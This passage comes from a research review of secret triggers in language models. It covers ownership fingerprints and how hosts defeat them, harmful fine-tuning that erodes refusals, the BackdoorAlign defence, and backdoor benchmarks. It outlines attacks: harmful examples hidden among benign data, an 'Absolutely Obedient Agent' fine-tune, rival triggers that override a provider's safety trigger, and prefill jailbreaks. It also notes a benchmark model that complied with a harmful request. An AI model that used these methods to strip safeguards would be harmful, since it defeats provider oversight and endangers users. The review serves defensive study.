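| The model is unusually certain of that reply | 5 | Make the reply inconspicuous in the model's probabilities |
| The secret doesn't look like a normal question | 4 | Make secrets indistinguishable from users' questions |
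| Traces of the fingerprint appear in ordinary answers | 3 | Keep fingerprints independent and hard to discover by prompting |

In the summary of results, all fingerprint queries were defeated for eight schemes, 94% for a ninth and 65% for the tenth. The models usually kept at least 90% of their original performance. A more lenient check sometimes recovered part of the evidence. For example, 5% of Chain & Hash queries still worked when the expected reply was accepted anywhere in the answer. But lenient checks also make false matches more likely, because an unrelated model is more likely to use a common word somewhere in a long answer than to begin with it.

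The percentages count single queries, while an owner would base a claim on many. This matters most for the scheme with the 65% result, which trains a statistical watermark into answers on one subject, such as health. The attack left 35% of answers with a signal that should appear in only 1% of unmarked answers. If the answers are independent, 35 detections out of 100 would still be very strong evidence, because chance predicts only one. Nasery and colleagues note that the owner could strengthen the case with more queries, but that the host might then work out the subject and block questions about it. They consider this scheme more secure than the ones that rely on memorised replies.

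Newer designs also spread the evidence over many answers. Sun and colleagues look for patterns in how a model connects its ideas, as described earlier. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's identity in the meaning of many natural answers, so the owner can recover it even if some answers have changed. According to that paper, the signature survives fine-tuning, pruning, merging with other models, lower-precision weights and altered inputs. A host that knows the method and tailors its countermeasures to it would be a harder test.

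### Fingerprints without a planted secret

Some fingerprinting methods rely on traits that a model already has. These methods cannot harm the model, and an owner can use them on a model released years ago. However, both the original and the copy have the trait, so a match shows that the two models are related but not which came first.

Some fingerprinting schemes search for odd inputs that make only the protected model respond in a certain way. The search usually produces gibberish, which a host can recognise and refuse. Nasery and colleagues tested two schemes that rely only on this method and defeated both, with almost no effect on ordinary users.

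Natural questions avoid that problem but can produce false matches, because unrelated models have learned many of the same facts, such as the names of capital cities. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) restricts the possible answers, which makes replies easier to compare. Unrelated models can still give the same answer, so the method also selects questions with a score computed only from the protected model.

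A third approach is to study how a model writes. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts and trained simple classifiers to identify which model wrote each answer from its layout, grammar, word choice and meaning.

| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy with all four kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families | 12.5% | 81.4% |
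| The same eight, after full paraphrasing and removal of formatting and punctuation | 12.5% | 55.9% |
| Pairs of Llama models | 50% | 61–72% |
| Three pairs of a large model and a smaller one distilled from it | 50% | 75%, 78% and 99.6% |

These results are impressive for single answers, but they don't establish who owns a model. The classifier picks a source from a fixed list, so it would attribute even an unlisted model's text to one of the models on the list. It also relies on differences between models, and could distinguish some LoRA-tuned models from their base model. An owner instead needs evidence of what a model and its descendant still have in common. Writing style could help an owner find suspicious models, but it would not prove that they were derived from the owner's model.

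### What has decided real disputes

In the two 2024 cases described earlier, admissions removed most of the doubt. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the leaked model was the company's. Nasery and colleagues credit black-box fingerprinting with helping to expose Llama3-V. According to Xu and colleagues, Llama3-V's developers acknowledged the violation.

An accused company may deny copying, as Upstage did in South Korea in January 2026. The start-up, part of a government programme to build Korean AI models, had just released Solar Open 100B, which it said it had trained from scratch. The head of another start-up, Sionic AI, accused it of fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was based on a comparison of the two models' published weights, not on a secret phrase.

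The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports in *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) that the accuser compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which help keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.989. The accuser said independent models should score about 0.38.

Upstage replied that these weights start near 1 in almost every model and stay close to it, so unrelated models also score about 0.99. For example, two independent lists of numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.990. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, and it was close to zero for the two disputed models. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, agreed that the Pearson correlation was the more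 sensible measure for these weights.

The compared weights also made up only about 0.0004% of the model, so even a real match would have left nearly all of it unexamined. In *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*, Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told Shim that the similarity did not justify the accusation. Lim suggested comparing the spread and actual values of the weights, and said unusually large or small weights in the same positions would be a better reason for suspicion.

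Besides criticising the statistic, Upstage presented records of the model's training at a public session the day after the accusation. It showed saved versions of the model from different stages, and logs of how the model's errors had fallen from the start. Someone who had only copied a finished model would have to fabricate these records. Upstage also said that the two models shared only about 40% of their vocabulary, compared with at least 70% for related models.

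The accuser deleted the original report and made a narrower claim. According to Lee, in *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계"*, the accuser now claimed that Upstage had taken most of GLM's training code without saying so. Upstage answered that it could not have copied training code that Zhipu had never published. Upstage remained in the government programme and released a second model under it in July 2026, according to Ahn (2026) in *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*.

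## Can a provider's hidden prompt keep a fine-tuned model safe?

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own servers, so it has more control than the owner of a leaked or copied model. It also runs the training and can add text to every system prompt, and BackdoorAlign relies on both of these abilities.

### How customers' data weakens refusals

Harmful fine-tuning needs little data, as the ten-example attack on a GPT model showed, and a customer can hide it among ordinary work. In the final version of *BackdoorAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue-summary examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, then answered 72% of harmful test questions, up from 3.27%. It still summarised dialogues as well as a model trained on clean data, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would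 not have noticed the attack.

Screening the uploads helps only in part because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out, it misses data that is not openly harmful but still weakens a model's safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless list-style questions and answers. The share of harmful answers on a safety test rose from 3.33% to 69.67%, compared with 64.00% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

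Customers can deliberately use fine-tuning to make a model unsafe. In one attack that Wang and colleagues tested, 100 harmless examples taught the model that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and it then answered 89.45% of harmful questions. *GradShield* (2026) cites another attack that hides harmful content in ciphertext to get it past standard checks.

### Eleven examples and 150 random tokens

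BackdoorAlign leaves the customer's data as it is and adds a few examples of its own:

1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens.
2. It picks eleven harmful questions, one from each category of a published safety test, such as malware, fraud and privacy violations. The original chat model writes a safe answer to each.
3. It puts the secret prompt before the system prompt in these eleven examples.
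4. It fine-tunes the model on the customer's examples and the eleven safe ones together.
5. Once the model is in service, it puts the same secret prompt before the system prompt for every question, harmful or not.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise a version of the two-part loss described earlier:

Σ −log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ), added up from i = 1 to N, plus Σ −log p_θ(aᵢ | s‖sᵢ, uᵢ), added up from i = N + 1 to M

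where uᵢ is a question, sᵢ its system prompt, aᵢ the answer, s the secret prompt, and ‖ joins two texts. The customer supplies the first N examples and the provider adds the rest. Only the answers count towards the loss, so the model has to respond to the secret prompt but doesn't have to memorise it.

Wang and colleagues argue that eleven examples are enough because the chat model already refuses harmful questions, so training only has to preserve that behavior when the secret prompt is present. A customer's harmful examples may even help by supplying the contrast described earlier. According to the team, the model still answers harmless questions because it has never learned to refuse them, and eleven examples are too few to teach it to do so.

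When the team removed the secret prompt from a defended model's input, the attack success rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%, so the prompt clearly matters. But the rate stayed far below the 94.91% of an undefended model, so the safe examples evidently also protected the model when the prompt was missing. Adding the prompt to a model that had not trained with it made almost no difference.

### How well it worked in the original tests

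The main test used 275 harmful questions. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share that the model did not refuse.

| Model and training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples, no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 safe examples, no trigger | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| With 11 safe examples and the trigger | 3.64% | 14.91% |

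The defended Llama model failed to refuse ten questions, compared with nine for the original. The defence only partly restored GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety. The defended model failed to refuse 41 questions, compared with 15 for the original.

The scoring can miss harmful replies because it counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, which includes "illegal" and "As an AI". A model could therefore give harmful instructions, add that they are illegal, and still pass. GPT-4's ratings of the same models suggest that this didn't distort the Llama result much. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), Llama scored 1.11 originally, 4.68 after the attack and 1.22 with the defence.

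The trigger made less difference when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 examples of real work:

| Customer's task | Task data only | Harmful data added, no defence | Safe examples, no trigger | Safe examples and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 6.55% | 72.00% | 22.55% | 10.55% |
| Writing database queries in SQL | 8.73% | 55.64% | 14.55% | 6.91% |

Task performance fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for SQL, on a scale where 1 means the wording fully matches the reference answers.

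Wang and colleagues also tested the defence for cases where customers upload no harmful data. Adding 55 safe examples containing the trigger to the 1,000 ordinary ones reduced the attack success rate to 0.73% on both tasks, which is lower than the original model's rate.

The choice of safe questions matters. Eleven questions picked at random from the safety test left a rate of 7.64%, and eleven written by a language model left 20.73%. The best result came from safe examples that covered exactly the categories in the test, so the protection might not extend to other harmful requests. Li and Kim's re-test on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, is reassuring because their defended model failed to refuse only 1.35% of them.

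### Does the prompt need to be secret?

A readable prompt worked almost as well as a random one. When the team used Llama 2's published default system prompt as the trigger, the attack success rate was 7.64%, and a safety prompt written by GPT-4 gave 7.27%. But a customer could guess a familiar prompt, attach it to harmful examples and train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues warn about this attack but don't measure how much damage it would do. A provider would also have to keep the model from revealing its system prompt to users.

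An even simpler alternative is to use more safe examples and no trigger:

| Safe examples added to 100 harmful ones | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | No | 34.91% |
| 100 | No | 33.09% |
| 200 | No | 9.82% |
| 300 | No | 4.73% |
| 11 | Yes | 3.64% |

The trigger thus replaces about 290 safe examples. That saves some training time on every job, but a provider could write 300 safe examples once and reuse them for every customer. The provider would then have no secret to protect and wouldn't need to process 150 extra tokens with every question. The comparison doesn't include the effect on the customer's own task, which might suffer more with 300 safe examples than with the eleven used alongside the trigger.

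### Rival triggers

Li and Kim largely confirmed the main result. Their defended Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 5.45%, or 15 of 275 questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered the rate from 94.7% to 6.9%.

They then considered a customer who doesn't know the secret prompt but plants a competing one. They put a new random string of similar length before the system prompt in some of the harmful examples. The model learns to respond safely after the secret prompt and harmfully after the new string, so the two conflict if both are present later.

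| Harmful examples without a trigger | Provider's triggered safe examples | Harmful examples with the rival trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0 | 5.45% |
| 100 | 11 | 11 | 18.86% |
| 0 | 11 | 111 | 26.79% |

This is a serious weakness, because the customer needs only ordinary access to the service. The defence still gave some protection, since even 26.79% is far below the 94.91% of an undefended model, and below the 34.91% that Wang and colleagues measured with safe examples and no trigger.

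The experiment also lacks a useful control. The first attack added a new trigger and eleven harmful examples, but Li and Kim did not test eleven extra harmful examples without a new trigger. Small changes in training can have a large effect on the results. With the same eleven rival examples, the attack success rate ranged from 12.83% to 33.21% across five combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Increasing the number of passes from five to six raised it from 18.86% to 33.21%.

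Li and Kim take this variation as evidence that the defence is fragile. They give a result without rival examples for only one of the five combinations, so some of the others might have been less safe even without those examples. The finding still matters to providers because customers may be able to choose settings that favour an attack. Wang and colleagues chose the number of passes and a learning-rate multiplier themselves when they used OpenAI's service.

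Li and Kim also found that BackdoorAlign gave almost no protection against a known attack at query time, which it was not designed to stop.

### Persistence, data and side effects

Li and Kim rate BackdoorAlign's persistence as fairly strong. The attack success rate was 8.0% after further fine-tuning on Alpaca and 7.27% after fine-tuning on Dolly. But the triggered safe examples were added again during this training, so the test shows that a provider can renew the protection, not that it lasts without renewal. A service that runs every training job could realistically do this, but these figures are not comparable with those for the fingerprint, which had to persist without being renewed.

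The hidden prompt's protection will probably weaken somewhat unless the provider renews it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 100 corrective examples cut a planted backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%.

Li and Kim also describe the extra data as typically less than 1% of the training set. In their experiment it was 11 examples out of 111, or about 10%. Eleven would be under 1% only if the customer uploaded at least 1,090 examples. A small number of examples may still work for larger uploads, since the poisoning study found that the number of triggered examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. But that finding may not hold for a protective trigger, which has to compete with harmful examples.

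The evidence on whether the defence weakens a model's other abilities is mixed. Li and Kim found that the defended model's MMLU score fell from 45.31 to 43.36 and its score on school maths problems from 24.03 to 18.35. They attribute this to the defence, but the model had also trained on 100 harmful examples, which can lower scores by themselves. They also tested it without the secret prompt, which a provider would always include. In the original tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 82.49% to 69.77% after the attack with no defence and to 69.17% with the defence, so nearly all of the loss came from the harmful data.

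A fairer test compares fine-tuning on harmless data with and without the defence. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and SQL examples. Ordinary fine-tuning gave scores of 45.78 on MMLU and 99.4 on SQL, while fine-tuning with BackdoorAlign gave 43.19 and 91.5. On GPT-4.1, MMLU fell from 86.40 to 84.31. The paper promotes a competing method, but Wang and colleagues also saw a small drop on harmless SQL data, from 0.95 to 0.92. The defence itself therefore probably reduces performance, though much less than harmful fine-tuning did on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

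### Other starting models and longer training

BackdoorAlign performed much worse in Hsiung and colleagues' tests. They compared it with SafeInstr, which adds safe examples without a trigger. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the version of their model with the most safety training.

| Customer's data | No defence | Safe examples, no trigger | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 64.00% | 44.33% | 27.33% |
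| 100 harmless list-style examples | 69.67% | 60.67% | 53.67% |
| 52,000 Alpaca examples | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |
| 16,000 dialogue summaries | 29.67% | 2.67% | 2.00% |

BackdoorAlign had the best result in every row. On the two large datasets, it also used fewer safe examples than SafeInstr, 1% of the data instead of 3%. But 1% of Alpaca is about 520 examples, so these results don't show whether eleven would be enough for a large upload. On the small datasets, where safe examples made up 10%, protection was far weaker than in the original paper.

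The starting model is one likely reason for the gap between Hsiung and colleagues' results and the original ones. Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim both used Meta's own chat model, while Hsiung and colleagues gave the base model a simpler form of safety training. If the trigger works by preserving existing refusals, it should help less when those refusals are weaker. However, this does not explain why, in Hsiung and colleagues' tests with the list-style examples, a model with no safety training gave only 14.00% harmful answers under BackdoorAlign. Hsiung and colleagues also scored answers with a moderation model instead of a list of phrases, which may account for some of the gap.

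Longer training also weakens the protection. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples for different numbers of passes. DeepAlign, one of the methods they compared, limits how much training can change the first few tokens of an answer and uses no trigger.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
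|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern, with rates of 43.2% and 37.6% under BackdoorAlign after 20 passes. Training on harmless data also weakened safety over time. After 20 passes through SQL examples, Llama's rate was 28.9% with BackdoorAlign and 45.0% with no defence.

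### Defences without a trigger

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defences against harmful fine-tuning by when the provider applies them. Before customers get access, the provider can train the model to resist later changes. During fine-tuning, it can limit what the customer's data does to the weights. Afterwards, it can repair the model.

Vaccine, an early protection method, disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe despite such changes. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Vaccine with a method that weakens the effect of harmful updates. Early protection needs no knowledge of the customer's data, but it may not be enough. In the SQL comparison in *Safety at One Shot*, Vaccine reduced the attack success rate only from 15.4% to 14.6%.

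*Antibody* (2026) adds a defence during fine-tuning. It uses what the model already knows about safety to give harmful examples less weight.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, works on each update to the weights. It relies on gradients, which are lists of numbers that tell the training program how to adjust the weights. At every step SPF calculates one gradient from the customer's examples and another from a single safe example, in which the model refuses to explain how to bypass safety checks. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A negative total means that the customer's update would make the model less safe, and SPF replaces the customer's gradient G_u with

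G = G_u − U·Uᵀ·G_u

where U contains the main directions of the safety gradient. As a simplified example with two weights, suppose the customer's gradient is (3, −1) and the safety direction is (0, 1). The total is −1, so SPF removes the second part and updates the model with (3, 0). The model can still learn the customer's task because safety depends on relatively few directions. In Llama, ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for maths.

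*Safety at One Shot*, which shares authors with the SPF paper, describes a way to repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. The provider trains the fine-tuned model for ten passes on one carefully chosen refusal. For GPT-4.1, the team used ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many.

The two papers list identical attack success rates for the undefended models, so it is reasonable to compare their results. All the models in the next table, except those in the first row, were trained on 100 harmful examples.

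| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the attack | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| None | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| SPF | 1.9% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| One-example repair | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

DeepAlign did better than BackdoorAlign on all three models without needing a secret prompt. SPF kept each model close to its original level of safety, so it looked excellent on Llama but left Mistral less safe than BackdoorAlign did. The one-example repair was clearly better than BackdoorAlign on Llama, somewhat better on Qwen and about equal on Mistral.

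The methods without a trigger also did less damage to the customer's work. The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on harmless SQL data. ConstrainedSFT limits how much fine-tuning changes the first tokens of an answer, and STAR-DSS adjusts the training token by token according to a safety signal.

| Defence | Attack success rate | SQL score | MMLU | Extra computing time |
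|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78 | None |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19 | 0.21 hours |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26 | 0.25 hours |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.70 | 2.45 hours |
| One-example repair | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.76 | 0.02 hours |

These comparisons come from researchers who designed two of the winning methods and chose the settings for BackdoorAlign. But three competing methods, DeepAlign, ConstrainedSFT and STAR-DSS, also beat BackdoorAlign, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the researchers' bias towards their own work. The scores don't measure whether a repaired model has begun to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, an obvious risk of training it repeatedly on a refusal.

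Repairing the model after fine-tuning has an advantage against rival triggers because the provider trains last. BackdoorAlign trains on the provider's and the customer's examples together, so the two behaviours compete. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues tested the repair on models in which the customer had planted a harmful trigger. With that trigger, the attack success rate fell from 92.7% to 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 82.4% to 18.2% on Mistral-7B, and from 92.7% to 10.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two results were slightly below the models' original rates. The provider did not need to know the customer's trigger to make the repair. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Li and Kim's rival-trigger test, which used an older model and different data.

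Long training is still a problem for many trigger-free methods. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences fail within five training passes over a mix of harmful and ordinary data, while its own method, SBR, remains effective for 50.

A provider can also combine a trigger with other measures, such as choosing safety examples unlike the customer's data. Hsiung and colleagues found that this makes safety training last longer. After fine-tuning on Alpaca under BackdoorAlign, 14.67% of answers were harmful when the 5,000 safety examples had been chosen to resemble Alpaca, compared with 5.67% when they had been chosen to be as different as possible.

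## Why do some hidden behaviours hold better than others?

Ordinary fine-tuning left a fingerprint intact in Li and Kim's re-test but broke SudoLM's medical gate. The behaviours themselves may explain the difference, but the methods also use different models, data and training. The Backdoor4Good benchmark makes a fairer comparison by training several behaviours in the same way.

### Four behaviours, one recipe

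Each task in Backdoor4Good (Li et al., March 2026) applies the rule described earlier, with a trigger T, an activation check A and a desired behaviour U. The trigger is a readable label, such as B4G_ACCESS_MODE, that only the model's owner can set in the system prompt.

| Task | Questions | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests | The model's usual answer | A refusal |
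| Style | General instructions from Alpaca | A plain answer | A fixed friendly sentence first |
| Identity | Who made or configured the model | A generic assistant reply | "B4G_PROFILE: B4G_Teams" |
| Access | Patients' medical questions | A disclaimer or referral | "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED", then a medical answer |

The team used LoRA to train each behaviour into four models, making four passes over 200 triggered and 200 clean examples. The next table gives the share of test prompts that produced the triggered behaviour, first with the trigger and then without it.

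| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Style | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.94 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Identity | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Access | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Fourteen of the 16 combinations worked every time. The weakest was access control on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.82. Ten to twenty triggered examples were enough for near-perfect results on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Trigger length made little difference, except that Gemma's access control was less stable with very short triggers.

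### What the tests measured

The access scores are weak evidence of whether a model withholds medical knowledge, because the test checks only for the phrase "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED". A model can print that phrase and then give bad advice. It can also give full dosing advice to a user without the trigger, and the test will record no leak as long as the phrase is absent. To find out what the model withholds, someone would have to read its answers to prompts without the trigger and check what they disclose.

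An owner wants a rate near zero without the trigger for the identity phrase, but the same result is worrying for safety. If the untriggered safety test also used harmful requests, the models almost never refused them. In the published example, the untriggered model complies with a request for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. Llama 2's chat models normally refuse nearly all harmful requests, so the 200 clean examples may have done the same damage as the harmful uploads that BackdoorAlign defends against.

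Li and colleagues also report that the training preserved the models' general abilities, but two of their five tests could hardly have shown a loss. One is RTE, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. All 16 trained models scored 50%, the score expected from guessing. RTE can reveal damage when a model starts out better than chance. In Li and Kim's re-test, the older and smaller Llama-2-7B models scored between 61% and 71% on RTE, and BackdoorAlign caused its largest drop on this test, from 71.1% to 63.5%.

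MNLI, a similar test with three possible answers, has the same problem. Guessing would score about 0.33, and the two Llama models scored between 0.36 and 0.42. Qwen2.5-7B started further above chance, so its scores could drop more, and they varied widely. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, it scored 0.86 after safety training and 0.72 after access training. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores for different tasks as nearly identical.

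The benchmark also includes no adversarial tests, such as nearly correct triggers, clever prompts or training data chosen to break the behaviour. The paper's evidence for calling the triggers "tamper-resistant" is that they often survived further training on ordinary data.

For that test, the team fine-tuned the models again on either Dolly or computer code. Dolly's general instructions resemble the original training data, and most triggers kept working. Code is less similar and weakened some of them. In certain models, safety was more sensitive than the other behaviours. Later fine-tuning also did more damage when the data contained its own system instructions than when it left the system prompt unchanged.

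Li and colleagues consider this weakening fairly benign because the model returns to its usual behaviour rather than acting erratically. That is reassuring when the hidden behaviour is a friendly opening sentence, but a weakened safety trigger lets through the harmful answers it was meant to stop. The persistence test also tracked only prompts that contained the trigger, so an access model could have stopped giving its disclaimer to users without the trigger and still scored perfectly.

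### Several triggers in one model

A company might want one model to carry a fingerprint, an access key and a safety trigger at once. When Li and colleagues trained safety, style, identity and access-control behaviours into a single model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still responded almost perfectly to each trigger. On Gemma-2-9B, access control became much less reliable, but the other three behaviours kept working.

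The team concludes that strong behaviours can suppress weaker ones. It describes Gemma's access trigger as highly reliable when trained alone, but the trigger's score in that setting was 0.82, the lowest in the benchmark. The trigger may have failed first simply because Gemma had never learned it well.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked at interference more closely. They trained eight triggers, each made of three rare words, into four Qwen and Llama models. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They also used two Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the language triggers during the original training.

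The researchers then removed one trigger at a time by training on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation. This took 20 updates, or roughly 200 triggered passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger or either case trigger also disabled the French one, but removing the "Bob" trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove in all the models, and on Llama-3.1-8B they still appeared nearly every time after the researchers removed triggers of other kinds.

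To explain which triggers fell together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each part of the network changed its activity during a removal. For a given trigger b, they compared the changes from removing another trigger b′ with those from removing b itself:

distance = Σ | change in part ℓ from removing b′ − change in part ℓ from removing b |, added up over all parts ℓ

where both changes are averages over prompts that contain b. Suppose a network has two parts. If removing French changes them by 0.4 and 0.1 and removing German changes them by 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A short distance means that the two removals do similar things to the network.

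Less of trigger b's effect remained at shorter distances, with average rank correlations between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Qwen and Llama models. The effect stayed strong until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

This makes it risky for an owner with several protective triggers to retire one. If an access key leaks and the owner trains the model to ignore it, the same training might disable a safety trigger. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three rare words. An owner could perhaps reduce the risk by making the triggers look different from each other. But the shared form can't be the full explanation, because the fixed sentences also had triggers of this form and survived.

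### Behaviour density and decision complexity

Li and Kim, who were not involved in Backdoor4Good, explain the differences between the three main methods with two properties of the hidden behaviour.

Behaviour density describes the range of outputs the trigger leads to. A behaviour is sparse if the trigger produces one particular output, and clustered if it enables a class of outputs. Decision complexity is the number of judgements the model makes before it responds. In a simple association, the model only recalls a memorised pair. A single-level decision takes one judgement, and a multi-level decision takes several.

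| Method | What the trigger leads to | What the model must judge | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | One fixed reply | Nothing beyond recalling the pair | Sparse, simple |
| BackdoorAlign | Any safe reply | Whether the trigger is present | Clustered, single-level |
| SudoLM | Any answer about the restricted subject | Whether the question is restricted, and whether the key is present | Clustered, multi-level |

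(A summary table in the paper's appendix swaps the patterns of BackdoorAlign and SudoLM, but the main text places them as shown here.)

Density should affect harmlessness and persistence. A fixed reply such as "hedgehog" has little to do with what a model normally writes, so learning it should disturb little else and later training should rarely affect it. Refusals and medical answers resemble much ordinary text, so training that changes when they appear is more likely to affect other answers, and ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to undo the change. Li and Kim expect sparse behaviours to have their own weaknesses, because prompts that resemble the trigger can set them off and reveal the secret.

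A rule's complexity should affect how reliably a model learns it and how many examples the model needs. SudoLM should refuse only if a question is restricted and the key is missing. Suppose the model gets each of these judgements right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. When a restricted question comes without the key, the model then gets both right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and leaks an answer the other 10%. The model also has to infer the boundary between restricted and public questions from examples, so an attacker can exploit the uncertain cases.

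Li and Kim's ratings of the three methods broadly follow this pattern:

| Property | Fingerprint | BackdoorAlign | SudoLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Good: easy to memorise | Good, if the safety examples are varied | Poor: the rule generalises badly |
| Harmlessness | Good: little interference | Poor: overlaps with ordinary answers | Poor: overlaps with ordinary answers |
| Persistence | Good: later training rarely overwrites it | Good, because the provider can renew it | Poor: ordinary fine-tuning breaks it |
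| Efficiency | Good: a handful of secrets | Mixed: few examples, but they must cover many harms | Poor: thousands of examples |
| Robustness | Poor: similar prompts set it off | Poor: a rival trigger can override it | Poor: prompt attacks get past it |
| Reliability | Poor: others can add a fingerprint | Poor: no defence against jailbreaks | Poor: invents restricted facts |

The table's "poor" rating for effectiveness is too harsh for SudoLM's medical gate, which handled 93% of direct questions correctly in the re-test. The rating fits the gate on individual authors better.

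### How well the account holds up

The account fits the three methods, but Li and Kim developed it with these methods in mind, so the fit is weak evidence. The three cases also can't separate the effects of the two properties. The fingerprint is lowest in both complexity and density, and SudoLM is highest in complexity and joint highest in density, so if SudoLM does badly, either property could be the reason.

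The judgements are harder to count than they appear in the table. With BackdoorAlign's trigger present, the model should still answer harmless questions, so it also has to judge whether a question is harmful. Meta's chat model could already make that judgement, which may be why BackdoorAlign often worked less well on Hsiung and colleagues' model, which had simpler safety training. The complexity of a behaviour may therefore depend on what the model can already do.

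The account also gives few testable predictions about robustness. Under it, sparse behaviours fail because of near misses and clustered ones because of bypasses, so a poor rating fits either type. Where the evidence allows a rough comparison, the result is the opposite of what the account predicts. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", and the model continues from there. Prefilling raised the success rate of attacks on BackdoorAlign from 5.45% to 94.55%. SudoLM's medical gate has a more complex rule, but it still withheld more than half of its restricted answers under prefill attacks. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

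Density and complexity don't fully explain how well fingerprints hold. The fingerprints that Nasery and colleagues compared in their work on scaling are all sparse and simple, but those with plausible replies survived fine-tuning far more often than those with random ones. They also differed in how much they harmed the model. With 1,024 fingerprints and random replies, secrets made of random tokens lowered general test scores less than natural English secrets did. How far training has to move the model from what it would normally write seems to matter as much as the number of possible outputs.

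The experiment by Bouger and colleagues provides better evidence on density, because the triggers had the same form and the team used the same training procedure for nearly all of them. None of the eight behaviours requires the model to judge the subject of a question, so they differ little in complexity. The two fixed-sentence behaviours are sparse and the other six are clustered, and the sparse ones survived the removal of other triggers better.

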